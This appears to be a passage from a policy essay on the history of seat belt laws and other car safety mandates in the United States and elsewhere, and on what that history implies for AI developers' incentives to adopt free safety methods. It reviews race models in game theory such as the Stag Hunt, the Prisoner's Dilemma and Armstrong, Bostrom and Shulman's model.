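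Cohen and Einav's analysis could explain results like those later ones. When they simply compared states, those with more belt use had more deaths, both inside and outside cars. But people in states with dangerous roads have more reason to buckle up, so the danger may cause the belt use. To avoid this problem, they used only the changes in belt use that followed changes in the law. They found that belt use reduced deaths among people in vehicles and had no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

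John Adams, a British geographer, applied risk compensation to wearing laws. *The Efficacy of Seat Belt Legislation* (Adams, 1982) surveyed countries with over 80 per cent of the world's cars and found that, after the 1973 oil crisis, road deaths fell more in the countries that did not pass wearing laws than in those that did. An earlier report by Adams, on 18 countries, had worried officials at the Department of Transport, who commissioned a critique of it from J. E. Isles. Isles examined eight of those countries, all European and all with wearing laws. According to Adams, in *Seat belt legislation and the Isles Report*, the Isles report, dated April 1981, found no detectable change in road death rates. The department did not publish it, and Parliament voted for the British wearing law a few months later without having seen it.

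Parliament should have seen the report, but neither comparison could easily detect a law's effect. Suppose a law raised the wearing rate from 30 to 60 per cent, car occupants made up half of all road deaths, and a fifth of the occupants who died were in back seats. Total road deaths should then fall by only about 6 per cent. The oil crisis changed traffic and speeds by different amounts in different countries, which could easily hide a fall of that size. In *Myth Inflation*, Adams also cites the Isles report against the department's claim of 200 lives saved a year. But Isles wrote almost two years before the British law began, so he can't have tested its effect.

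Drivers would have to drive much more dangerously to cancel the full benefit of wearing a belt. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death in a crash by 45 per cent, the wearer would have to crash 1/0.55 times as often, or 82 per cent more. A rise in the wearing rate from a third to 90 per cent would then increase harm to pedestrians by more than a third. Durbin and Harvey found that after Britain's wearing law, deaths and serious injuries fell by half a per cent among pedestrians, but rose by 5 per cent among cyclists and 3 per cent among back-seat passengers. None of these changes was statistically significant.

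Partial compensation is harder to rule out. Cohen and Einav list Harvey and Durbin's *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* among the studies that found significantly more deaths outside cars, though the figures that include serious injuries show no clear change. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* attributes the changes for other road users to normal fluctuations. In one of Cohen and Einav's own models, deaths outside vehicles rose by about 8 per cent after primary laws, which they could not explain. That increase was no longer significant in Anderson and colleagues' longer data, but some of their models that gave more weight to populous states also showed more such deaths after a switch to primary enforcement. All this evidence is consistent with a small amount of compensation, but not with Peltzman's complete offset.

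### Why the American laws came when they did

By 1984 Australia had required people to wear seat belts for more than a decade, and several European countries had done so for almost as long. American states then passed many such laws within three years. The best explanation is a federal decision that gave car makers a strong reason to want these laws, not any important new discovery about belts.

On 17 July 1984 NHTSA amended FMVSS 208 to require automatic protection in the front seats of new cars, phased in between September 1986 and September 1989. Automatic protection meant air bags or belts that closed around people without any action by them. The government would drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the American population passed wearing laws that met certain conditions by April 1989. Carmakers could therefore hope to avoid an expensive equipment mandate by getting legislatures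 to make drivers wear belts instead.

They set up a coalition to campaign for state laws with NHTSA and safety groups, which had their own reasons to want people to wear belts. New York's law took effect less than five months after the decision, so its legislators were probably already working on it. New Jersey, Illinois and Michigan followed in 1985. Opponents mostly objected on grounds of individual rights or feared that police would use the laws to stop Black drivers. Cohen and Einav found no sign that states acted in response to rising deaths. According to an NHTSA survey of how the laws passed, their timing depended largely on crowded legislative agendas and governors' priorities.

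Car makers got the wearing laws they wanted, but the requirement for automatic protection took effect without the exemption they had sought. They met it at first mainly with automatic belts and later with air bags.

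## Later car safety devices, with and without mandates

American carmakers resisted the three-point belt but may not resist every safety device the same way. Since the mid-1960s they have added collapsible steering columns, air bags, electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking. Most new vehicles had each of these devices before a federal rule fully applied, but in most cases makers already had reason to expect the rule, so this early adoption may not have been fully voluntary.

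The table gives the percentage of new vehicles with each device. Light trucks include pickups, vans and SUVs. The braking figure comes from *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. The other figures come from Kahane.

| Device | Vehicles | Rule issued | Share in the model year before | Share in the last model year before the rule fully applied |
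|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering column | Cars | February 1967 | 0 (1966) | 63 (1967) |
| Collapsible steering column | Light trucks | November 1979 | 61 (1979) | 79 (1981) |
| Driver's air bag | Cars | September 1993 | 63 (1993) | 100 (1997) |
| Stability control | Cars | April 2007 | 20 (2006) | 89 (2011) |
| Stability control | Light trucks | April 2007 | 31 (2006) | 94 (2011) |
| Emergency braking | Cars and light trucks | May 2024 | At least 95 (2023, makers in a voluntary agreement) | Not yet in force |

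### Steering columns and windscreens

The old steering column was a rigid pole attached to the front of the car. In a frontal crash, the crumpling front pushed the column back towards the driver as the driver moved forward. The new column had tubes that slid inside one another. One section, in the engine compartment, shortened so that the wheel stayed in place. Another, in front of the driver, held something like crushable mesh, which collapsed at a controlled force when the driver's chest hit the wheel. Kahane estimates that the new column cut drivers' deaths in frontal crashes by about 12 per cent.

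Every car that General Motors, Chrysler and American Motors built in North America for model year 1967 had an energy-absorbing steering column. Those cars went on sale in autumn 1966, a few months before the government proposed requiring the column in all cars. But the agency that buys the government's cars was already preparing safety standards for them, and the rule for all cars copied its steering column standard. Official notices appeared in March and July 1966, before Congress passed the safety act, so they probably concerned these purchasing standards. The makers must have started engineering the column before those notices appeared, but the prospect of losing government orders, or of having to build two kinds of column, may still have persuaded them to put it in every car at once.

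The same companies were slower to fit the new column to light trucks, which the 1968 standard exempted. Hardly any light trucks had it until 1973, when General Motors and Jeep fitted it to all of theirs. The share then stayed between 49 and 56 per cent until 1978, so about half of new light trucks still lacked a proven device. By that year NHTSA was considering extending the rule to light trucks, and it issued the extension in November 1979. The share reached 78 per cent in model year 1980 and 100 per cent in 1982, after the rule took effect. Cars had made the whole change in two years. Part of the difference was technical, because some vans had nearly vertical columns that could not easily pass the test. Kahane is also less sure of the dates for trucks.

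A better windscreen spread with much less prompting. The plastic layer in the old laminated glass tore when a head hit it at about 13 miles an hour, and the broken edges cut people's faces. Glass and car makers doubled the thickness of the plastic and loosened its bond with the glass, so that the windscreen bulged instead of tearing at speeds of up to 22 to 29 miles an hour. The new windscreen reduced serious facial cuts by 74 per cent. All American cars had it from model year 1966, which went on sale about a year before Congress passed the safety act. Car makers probably found the decision easy because every car needs a windscreen, and customers didn't have to ask for this one or learn to use it.

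### Air bags

NHTSA began considering air bags in 1969 because so few people wore belts, and in 1970 it proposed a rule on automatic protection. The rule was due to take effect in January 1972, but NHTSA postponed or cancelled it several times. Meanwhile, General Motors offered air bags as an option on large Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles. It expected to sell 100,000 cars with them, according to Jalopnik's *GM Introduced Airbags So You Wouldn't Have To Use A Shoulder Belt*, but the public bought only 10,281.

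NHTSA later commissioned a study of this failure, Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983). It drew on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers, and concluded that anyone selling air bags would first have to calm the fears and doubts that let buyers dismiss air bags as poor value.

Those doubts were reasonable in the 1970s. Smith (1977) explained in *Air Bag Update* that General Motors had put about 11,000 cars with air bags on the road, and after 400 million miles there was still too little data to measure the benefit. In 1977 NHTSA predicted that air bags would cut an unbelted person's risk of death by 40 per cent, but the actual reduction for unbelted drivers was about 14 per cent.

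From model year 1976 to 1983, while the requirement was repeatedly delayed, no maker offered an air bag on a new American car. Government purchasing helped bring them back. In about 1985 the federal government bought 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver air bags, and Mercedes made them standard on all its 1986 cars. Then the 1984 decision on automatic protection took effect, and every maker had to choose between air bags and automatic belts.

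At first, more than 90 per cent of the cars that complied had automatic belts. But buyers soon showed they preferred air bags, and in mid-1988 Chrysler committed to switching. NHTSA helped by letting carmakers that fitted a driver's air bag leave the passenger's side without automatic protection until 1993. The share of new cars with at least one air bag rose from 3 per cent in 1989 to 33 per cent in 1991 and 84 per cent in 1994. Air bags became compulsory only under a later rule, issued in September 1993. So the mandate made carmakers add automatic protection, and buyers largely decided which kind.

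The mandate also did some harm. Carmakers had to protect unbelted dummies in a 30-mile-an-hour barrier crash, so they built air bags that often inflated at 200 miles an hour or more, which could kill a child sitting too close. Kahane estimates that these bags caused a net increase of 188 deaths among child passengers between 1993 and 2012. In March 1997 NHTSA allowed an easier test, and by model year 1999 nearly all new cars had less forceful bags. Air bags have saved far more people than they have killed, but a mandate can keep a mistake in place until the regulator changes the test.

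### Stability control

Electronic stability control is the best example of a device that spread without a rule. It compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. Mercedes first offered it in 1997, ten years before NHTSA issued a requirement. NHTSA later found that it prevented 60 per cent of fatal crashes that began with a rollover for cars, and 74 per cent for light trucks.

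Carmakers first put electronic stability control in expensive cars and SUVs. The share of light trucks with it rose from 17 per cent in model year 2005 to 31 per cent in 2006 and 49 per cent in 2007. Most of the 2007 models had probably been designed before the rule requiring it came out in April of that year. The share rose more slowly in cars, where it was about 12 per cent from 2003 to 2005 and 20 per cent in 2006 and 2007.

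The rule required stability control in 55 per cent of each maker's new vehicles in model year 2009, 75 per cent in 2010, 95 per cent in 2011 and all of them in 2012. Kahane notes that the industry was well ahead of this schedule in 2009. More than 80 per cent of light trucks had stability control that year, but only 36 per cent of cars did. The share of cars rose to 75 per cent a year later, as makers added it to their cheaper models. Without the rule, all new light trucks might well still have had stability control eventually, perhaps a few years later. The mandate made much more difference for people who bought inexpensive cars.

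### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver does not react in time. In 2016 IIHS and NHTSA brokered a pledge by 20 carmakers to put it in at least 95 per cent of their lighter vehicles by 2023, and in at least 95 per cent of all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. They met both targets. Stellantis was the last to do so, meeting the second target with the heavier vehicles it built in the year to August 2026.

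The agreement set a low standard. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 miles an hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles an hour, or by 5 miles an hour in both. It did not have to detect pedestrians. Makers could also have met the second target while leaving many of their heaviest vehicles without the system, because the 95 per cent applied to all their vehicles together.

The federal rule requires much more. In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write it, and in May 2024 the agency issued it as FMVSS 127. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA expected this to save at least 360 lives a year. The carmakers' trade association asked the agency to reconsider, got only small changes, and sued in January 2025 (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The court put the case on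 hold while the new administration reviewed the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline of its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that almost all new light vehicles already had automatic braking but that the technology had not improved as much as expected. Early tests of 2025 models showed that it still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the extension "an unnecessary delay".

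So a voluntary agreement put a basic version in nearly every new car years before a mandate could have. That speed is an advantage because NHTSA takes a long time to write rules. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), Congress ordered 22 rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had finished six, all late. But ten years after the agreement, many cars still can't do what the mandate would require. The agreement was also not quite independent of government, since the regulator helped negotiate it and could have begun writing a rule if the makers had refused.

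### What moved the makers

Published crash ratings are the most promising substitute for a mandate. Since 1979 NHTSA has crashed new cars into a barrier at 35 miles an hour with belted dummies inside and published the results. Carmakers don't have to reach any particular score, but scores improved steadily up to 1991, while belted drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 20 to 25 per cent. Other changes to cars could explain some of that fall, but the scores do correspond to risk in real crashes. When two cars of equal weight collided head-on, the driver of the car with a good score was 15 to 25 per cent less likely to die than the driver of the car with a poor score.

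Ratings probably also helped to spread two improvements to the belt. A pretensioner pulls the belt tight as a crash begins, and a load limiter lets it give slightly to reduce the pressure on the chest. Kahane counts both as voluntary. Fewer than 1 per cent of new cars had both in 1996, half did in 2001 and all did by 2007. The two features lowered the forces on the dummies in NHTSA's rating tests, so a maker that wanted more stars had a good reason to add them. IIHS similarly credits its own ratings for braking systems that exceed the 2016 agreement. IIHS is not a neutral judge of its own ratings, but it added tests with pedestrians in 2019 and at higher speeds in 2024, and many current systems can handle both.

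A rating stops working as an incentive once nearly every car gets full marks, so the test has to keep getting harder. Carmakers can evidently lobby against ratings as well as rules. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that NHTSA planned to add pedestrian braking and three other features to its ratings from model year 2026, then delayed this by a year after the carmakers' association complained that the agency had not published its test procedures.

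Insurers mattered mostly through IIHS, which ran tests and helped arrange the braking agreement. The effect of lawsuits is harder to judge. A company that leaves out a proven device may have to pay damages, but the timing of these cases doesn't suggest that liability was the main cause. Buyers' demand for air bags was weak in 1975, when hardly anyone had seen one work, and strong around 1990.

Voluntary adoption was most successful where the device was cheap to add to parts the car already had, or where a public test showed buyers which cars were better. Stability control, for example, builds on antilock brakes and shares components with them. It also helped that these devices need no action by the driver, so carmakers did not have to worry that customers would leave them unused, as Nash's customers had done with seat belts. For that reason, they are an easier test of voluntary adoption than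 the seat belt was.

### From new cars to most cars

Even a device in every new car takes more than a decade to reach nearly all the cars on the road. Suppose *s*(*y*) is the share of cars from model year *y* that have the device, and *w*(*a*) is the share of cars on the road that are *a* years old. The share of all cars with the device in year *t* is then

Σ *w*(*a*) × *s*(*t* − *a*), summed over every age *a*.

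Once *s* reaches 1, the total rises only as fast as owners scrap their old cars. Kahane's figures show similar delays for three devices.

| Device | In virtually all new cars | In half of cars on the road | In 90% of cars on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point belts, front | 1974 | 1978 | 1987 |
| Three-point belts, outer rear | 1990 | About 1995 | 2004 |
| Driver's air bag | 1995 | 2000 | 2008 |

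Stability control was in every new car by model year 2012, but in only about a fifth of cars on the road that year. A delay in fitting a safety device therefore leads to deaths long after every new car has it. If NHTSA postpones its braking rule by two years, cars built with weaker systems during the delay will still be in use in the 2040s.

A wearing law works much faster because it applies to old cars as well as new ones. By 1984, when New York's law took effect, about 83 per cent of American cars on the road had three-point belts in front, up from at most 29 per cent in 1975, when nearly all the others had lap belts. Kahane estimates that safety equipment of all kinds saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988, and attributes the increase to the wearing laws. Most of the belts that saved those extra people were already in their cars when the states passed the laws.

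## When a free safety method is adopted without a requirement

A company that nobody compels will adopt a safety method if it expects to gain more from the method than it spends. The possible gains are extra profit from sales (*S*), damages it avoids paying to injured people (*L*) and penalties it avoids (*P*), including those of a rule it expects later. The costs are the licence fee (*F*), the cost of building the method into the product (*C*), any lost performance (*Q*) and any delay (*D*). The company adopts when

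*S* + *L* + *P* > *F* + *C* + *Q* + *D*.

A free design sets *F* to zero and leaves the other six terms unchanged. Suppose, for illustration, that a car maker sells a million cars a year and expects a better belt to bring $4 million in extra profit from safety-minded buyers and save $1 million in damages. No law threatens it with penalties. The belts would cost $10 million, complaints about comfort $1 million and a delayed launch another $1 million. If the patent owner charges $1 a car, the total cost is $13 million against a gain of $5 million, so the maker rejects the belt. If the owner waives the fee, the cost falls to $12 million, which still exceeds the gain. The maker would then adopt the belt only if it faced a fine of more than $7 million for leaving it out, or if something else changed the totals, such as a crash rating that raised the extra profit above $11 million.

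Waiving the fee for a safety method changes a company's decision only if the company was already close to adopting it. This condition leaves out conscience and pride, which may have motivated Volvo's president, but it fits most of what Detroit's carmakers did.

### Did the market fail, or did people just not want belts?

Economists usually expect markets to supply some safety. If a product's maker and buyers both know how dangerous it is, and the maker pays for the harm it causes, the maker will invest about the right amount in safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) reviews this theory before applying it to AI.

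Cars arguably met none of these conditions. If buyers considered the risk one trip at a time, as Slovic and his colleagues thought, they misjudged it. They also could not easily compare products, since two-thirds of the belt brands that Consumers Union tested in 1956 failed and NHTSA published no crash ratings until 1979. Crashes can also harm people other than the buyer. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Belts protect strangers less than brakes do, but an unbelted driver's family and insurers still bear part of the cost of the injuries.

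Low demand for seat belts may have reflected what people wanted. A belt was a nuisance on every trip, and an adult may reasonably prefer comfort to a small gain in safety. If so, a mandate made those buyers pay more for belts than the belts were worth to them.

Ford charged $9 for seat belts in 1956. At the 1970s rate of one death per 3.5 million trips, someone who makes 800 car trips a year for ten years has about a 1 in 440 chance of dying in a crash. A lap belt worn every time prevents 27 per cent of deaths, so it would save about one such person in 1,600. By this rough estimate, a buyer who refused to pay $9, and had no other objection to belts, was valuing his life at less than about $15,000, or roughly three years of a typical family's income. Few people can have valued their lives so little, and the implied value would be even lower if driving was more dangerous in 1956, as it probably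 was.

So the price can't explain the refusals. Either buyers misjudged the risk or they disliked belts so much that they didn't expect to wear them. The argument from preferences has some force in the second case, but there it rests on discomfort, which a better belt could reduce. It also doesn't apply to passengers, who had no say in which car the owner bought.

In AI, one company often bears the cost of a problem that another could fix. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies pay for such accidents, while the provider earns only the fees it can negotiate. Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because its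 fees give it only part of what a safer model is worth to others. In Tsoy's analysis, requiring a minimum safety level raises investment, though a strict requirement could drive the provider out of the market. The results apply to everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not to catastrophes.

### Two games between developers

Competition complicates the adoption condition because a developer's gain from a safety method may depend on whether its competitors also use it. Competitors that skip the method may release their products sooner and take the developer's customers.

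Two games describe different versions of this problem. In an assurance game, also called a Stag Hunt, each developer would adopt the method if it were sure the other would. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each developer gains by skipping the method whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both adopted it than if neither did. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better.

| This developer | Its rival | Payoff in the assurance game | Payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
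|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts | Adopts | 4 | 3 |
| Adopts | Skips | 0 | 0 |
| Skips | Adopts | 3 | 4 |
| Skips | Skips | 2 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival adopts, and call the four payoffs, from top to bottom, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Askell and colleagues assume that a developer adopts when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In the assurance game, a developer expects to do better by adopting when 4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability it gives to its rival adopting. It therefore adopts if *p* is above two-thirds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it expects to do better by not adopting, whatever the value of *p*.

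Suppose an inventor waives a fee worth half a point to each adopter. In the assurance game, a developer then needs to be only 50 per cent confident that its rival will adopt, so free sharing helps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, adopting now earns 3.5 points if the rival adopts and 0.5 if it doesn't, but skipping earns 4 and 2, so the developer still skips.

Assurance, such as audits or published test results that let rivals check on each other, raises *p*. In the assurance game, that can be enough to get developers to adopt the method. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer that knows its rival will adopt still does better by not adopting, since it gets 4 instead of 3.

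A mandate with a fine of 2.5 points lowers the payoffs from skipping to 0.5 and −0.5 in the assurance game and to 1.5 and −0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adopting is then the better choice in both games, whatever the rival does. Waiving a large enough fee could have the same effect, but a fee can't fall below zero, whereas a government can keep raising a fine and can also pay developers to adopt.

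Companies interact repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues point out that the threat of retaliation can then make a Prisoner's Dilemma more like an assurance game. They argue that drug companies, which gain from being early, don't race each other to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers have raised the minimum standard. Outside pressure still seems to help when an industry regulates itself. The American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator can back the institute with sanctions.

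### Which game are AI developers playing?

The answer depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, models two sides that can each build superintelligent AI or hold off. The winner of a race gains *W* and the loser loses the same amount. With probability *q*, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides lose *D*. If neither builds, both get zero.

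A side that builds while its rival holds off expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is worse than holding off when

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold risk is 10 per cent. The race is an assurance game above that threshold and a Prisoner's Dilemma below it. The difficulty is that a company head who hopes AI will cure ageing in time for him may think winning (*W*) is nearly as good as disaster is bad, which would bring the threshold close to 50 per cent.

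In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a similar result with a more detailed model, in which two firms decide when to stop developing a technology that could destroy both their businesses. When the risk is low relative to the profits, each keeps going whatever its rival does. When it's high, each prefers to stop only if the other stops. In January 2026 a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers didn't commit them to anything, but if they meant what they said, they see themselves in an assurance game.

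Better information doesn't always help in these models. Fudenberg and Koh find that if firms trust each other only moderately, detecting a rival's stop faster can at first make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop. Very fast detection removes the problem. A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again. They race when risk is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems for a while.

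Firms also differ in how willing they are to adopt safety methods. Another forum post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, argues that reckless labs may reject even convincing safety research for financial reasons, while cautious labs resist the same temptation because of their leaders' values. If so, the developers that most need a free method are the least likely to adopt it.

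### What race models imply about cheaper safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known early model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

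Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

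or full safety if that exceeds 1. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it's 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, it falls to zero. Information makes matters worse here, since the two fully hostile teams run a 67 per cent risk if they know their own capabilities.

The model can easily be extended to a method where full safety lowers a team's score by *t* points instead of 1. The formula then becomes *s* = *μ*/(*t* × *e* × *n*). Five hostile teams with *μ* = 1 choose a safety level of 0.2 when *t* is 1, 0.4 when *t* is 0.5, and full safety once *t* falls to 0.2. So in this model a smaller score loss always helps, and a small enough one makes a mandate unnecessary. Waiving a licence fee would help only as far as it reduced *t*.

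That conclusion assumes that every team is building the most capable AI it can. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops this assumption and models two rival states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version it understands better. Each side loses 1 if there is a disaster, *e* if its rival wins the race, and nothing if it wins.

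Making the most powerful version safer reduces the danger each time a state deploys it, but may also lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have held back. In one example with fairly low enmity (*e* = 0.3), one state starts ahead of the other. If each deployment of the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states can hold back, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If the chance is below about 17 per cent, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have.

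In the example, when the risk per deployment is 21 per cent, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4 per cent. If researchers cut the risk per deployment to 16 per cent, the chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Even if they cut it to 5 per cent, the lowest value the example allows, the race is slightly more dangerous than it was at 21 per cent.

In this model, cheaper or better safety backfires only if danger is holding competitors back and the improvement is too small to offset the bolder behaviour it encourages. Competitors that are very hostile to each other may already be deploying their most powerful technology, in which case any improvement helps. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes delay sharing safety results until the results would reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a weaker version of the technology safer so that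 states choose it over the more powerful one.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, applies the same idea to companies. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* starts with researchers finding a cheap way to align many AI systems and telling every company about it, much like Volvo's gift. The accompanying post, *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, warns that technical research alone may not be enough. Risk compensation among drivers seems to have been small at most. It could be larger among AI developers, because taking more risk might win a developer a market, whereas it saves a driver only a few minutes.

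In recent models, speed matters more. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a scenario and doesn't defend as a forecast. Requiring every lab to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, up from 5 per cent, would lower the risk to 53.6 per cent. A common rule on how much goes into capability research would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 4.1 per cent. If these results are roughly right, a mandate to use a safety method could reduce risk much less than a mandate to slow down.

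Gan also finds that the race could end if every lab immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, because none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Labs would have to give away much more than Volvo did, since Volvo shared its seat belt design but not its plans for faster cars. In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some discoveries, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

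The balance between safety and speed also depends on the number of competitors and the size of the market. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. They also find that above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. But being first isn't always an advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms may instead wait and learn from their rivals' mistakes, so too few enter the market.

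Almost all of this work is theoretical and rests on assumptions about payoffs that nobody has measured. In a rare experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a simplified race and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The experiment varied how much risk the unsafe choice carried for the person making it. As the title indicates, players took the unsafe option when they were behind. This supports Stafford and colleagues' concern about capable laggards, though people playing a game have far less at stake than a company or a state.

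### How well the belt comparison fits

A seat belt protects the person who wears it, so car makers could try to sell it to the people it would save. Many AI harms fall on outsiders. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to assess defendants before trial, where bias harms the accused, not the buyer. Extra sales (*S*) are therefore a weaker motive for AI safety than for car safety. Liability (*L*) can make up the difference only if victims can identify and sue the developer, and no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. The argument from real preferences is also much weaker here, because a customer's choice doesn't show what outsiders would accept.

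The seat belt comparison can understate developers' incentive to adopt AI safety methods, because some alignment methods improve the product, while a belt adds nothing to the drive. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers teaches it to follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and customers will pay for a model that follows instructions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) presents a method that adds synthetic text to a model's training data and only marginally affects its general abilities. The paper argues that developers are more likely to use a method if it is simple to add and reduces capability very little. Such methods resemble the stronger windscreen of 1966, which spread before any federal rule because every car needed a windscreen anyway. Long tests before a release, or limits on what a model will do for paying customers, are more like the belt.

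Bohlin's belt design was also stable, so a carmaker could keep buying much the same parts for years, whereas an AI developer has to apply a safety method to each new model and check that it still works. OpenMined's *Autonomous Driving's Seat Belt Moment*, an article on self-driving cars, argues that a company can't cut the safe part out of a trained model and give it away as Volvo gave away the belt. It would have to give competitors the whole model or the valuable data behind it. OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, suggests letting rivals train their models on selected data without seeing the data. The article overstates the problem for AI in general, since a lab can publish a training recipe or a test and keep its model. Still, a developer that receives a recipe has more work left to do than a carmaker that received the belt design, and has to repeat that work for each new model.

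Customers are less able to judge the safety of AI than of cars. Anyone could see whether a car had belts, but even experts struggle to tell from a neural network's workings how it will behave. However, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can build in a safeguard without persuading each user to turn it on. This would remove the main obstacle American seat belts faced after 1968, which was getting people to wear them.

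### The opposite lesson from Volvo

Some writers, most fully the law professor Yonathan Arbel, use Volvo to argue that safety practice can come before regulation. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Arbel notes that Volvo made its belt standard nine years before federal law required belts in American cars, and that the nuclear industry founded its own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, before regulators had codified the same norms. Arbel thinks American politics now leaves little room for mandates and proposes rewards instead, including tax credits for safety research, tax reductions for customers who choose certified systems, preference in government purchasing, and a presidential medal.

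The history supports part of this. Seat belts spread in Sweden with official testing but no equipment mandate, and a government order for 5,000 cars helped to bring back the air bag. Rewards can also more than cover the cost of adopting a method, which waiving a fee can't do. But Volvo's example shows only that one company can lead, and others may not follow. Eight years after Volvo adopted the three-point belt, it was still the only make selling it in America. The nuclear institute is also a weak example of safety without regulation, because it has worked alongside a regulator with the power to punish.

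Rewards also work only if there is a safety improvement to reward, and Arbel concedes that AI doesn't yet have an equivalent of the three-point belt. Arbel also concedes that models' scores on many safety tests rise with their general ability, so a good score may only mean that a model is capable. Subsidies can even do harm. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that divide their spending between performance and safety. In this model, subsidising a developer that worries much more about safety than its rivals usually makes the race safer, but subsidising one that worries only a little more often makes it more dangerous.

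Arbel admires Volvo's gift but wouldn't rely on companies to repeat it. A lab that publishes a safety breakthrough pays for the research while its competitors use the result for free, so labs have a reason to keep breakthroughs secret. Arbel suggests patents with compulsory licensing at a modest royalty. The adoption condition makes this more attractive, because if the royalty is a small part of the cost of adopting a method, it will deter few developers and will pay someone to invent the next one. The scheme would be hard to enforce, though, because outsiders usually can't see how a lab has trained its model, whereas they can check how a car maker has anchored a belt.

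## Which free safety methods AI developers use

AI developers readily use published safety methods that also make a model easier to sell. They less often use methods that mainly protect outsiders, and they have weakened several promises that could have forced them to pause. The evidence is patchier than for cars because developers do most of their work on models in private. Researchers have to rely on tests of finished products, audits of public documents and what the companies choose to disclose.

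Like a seat belt, a safety method has to be used as well as installed. It has to stay on wherever the model runs, including inside the company and in copies that other people download.

### Training on human feedback

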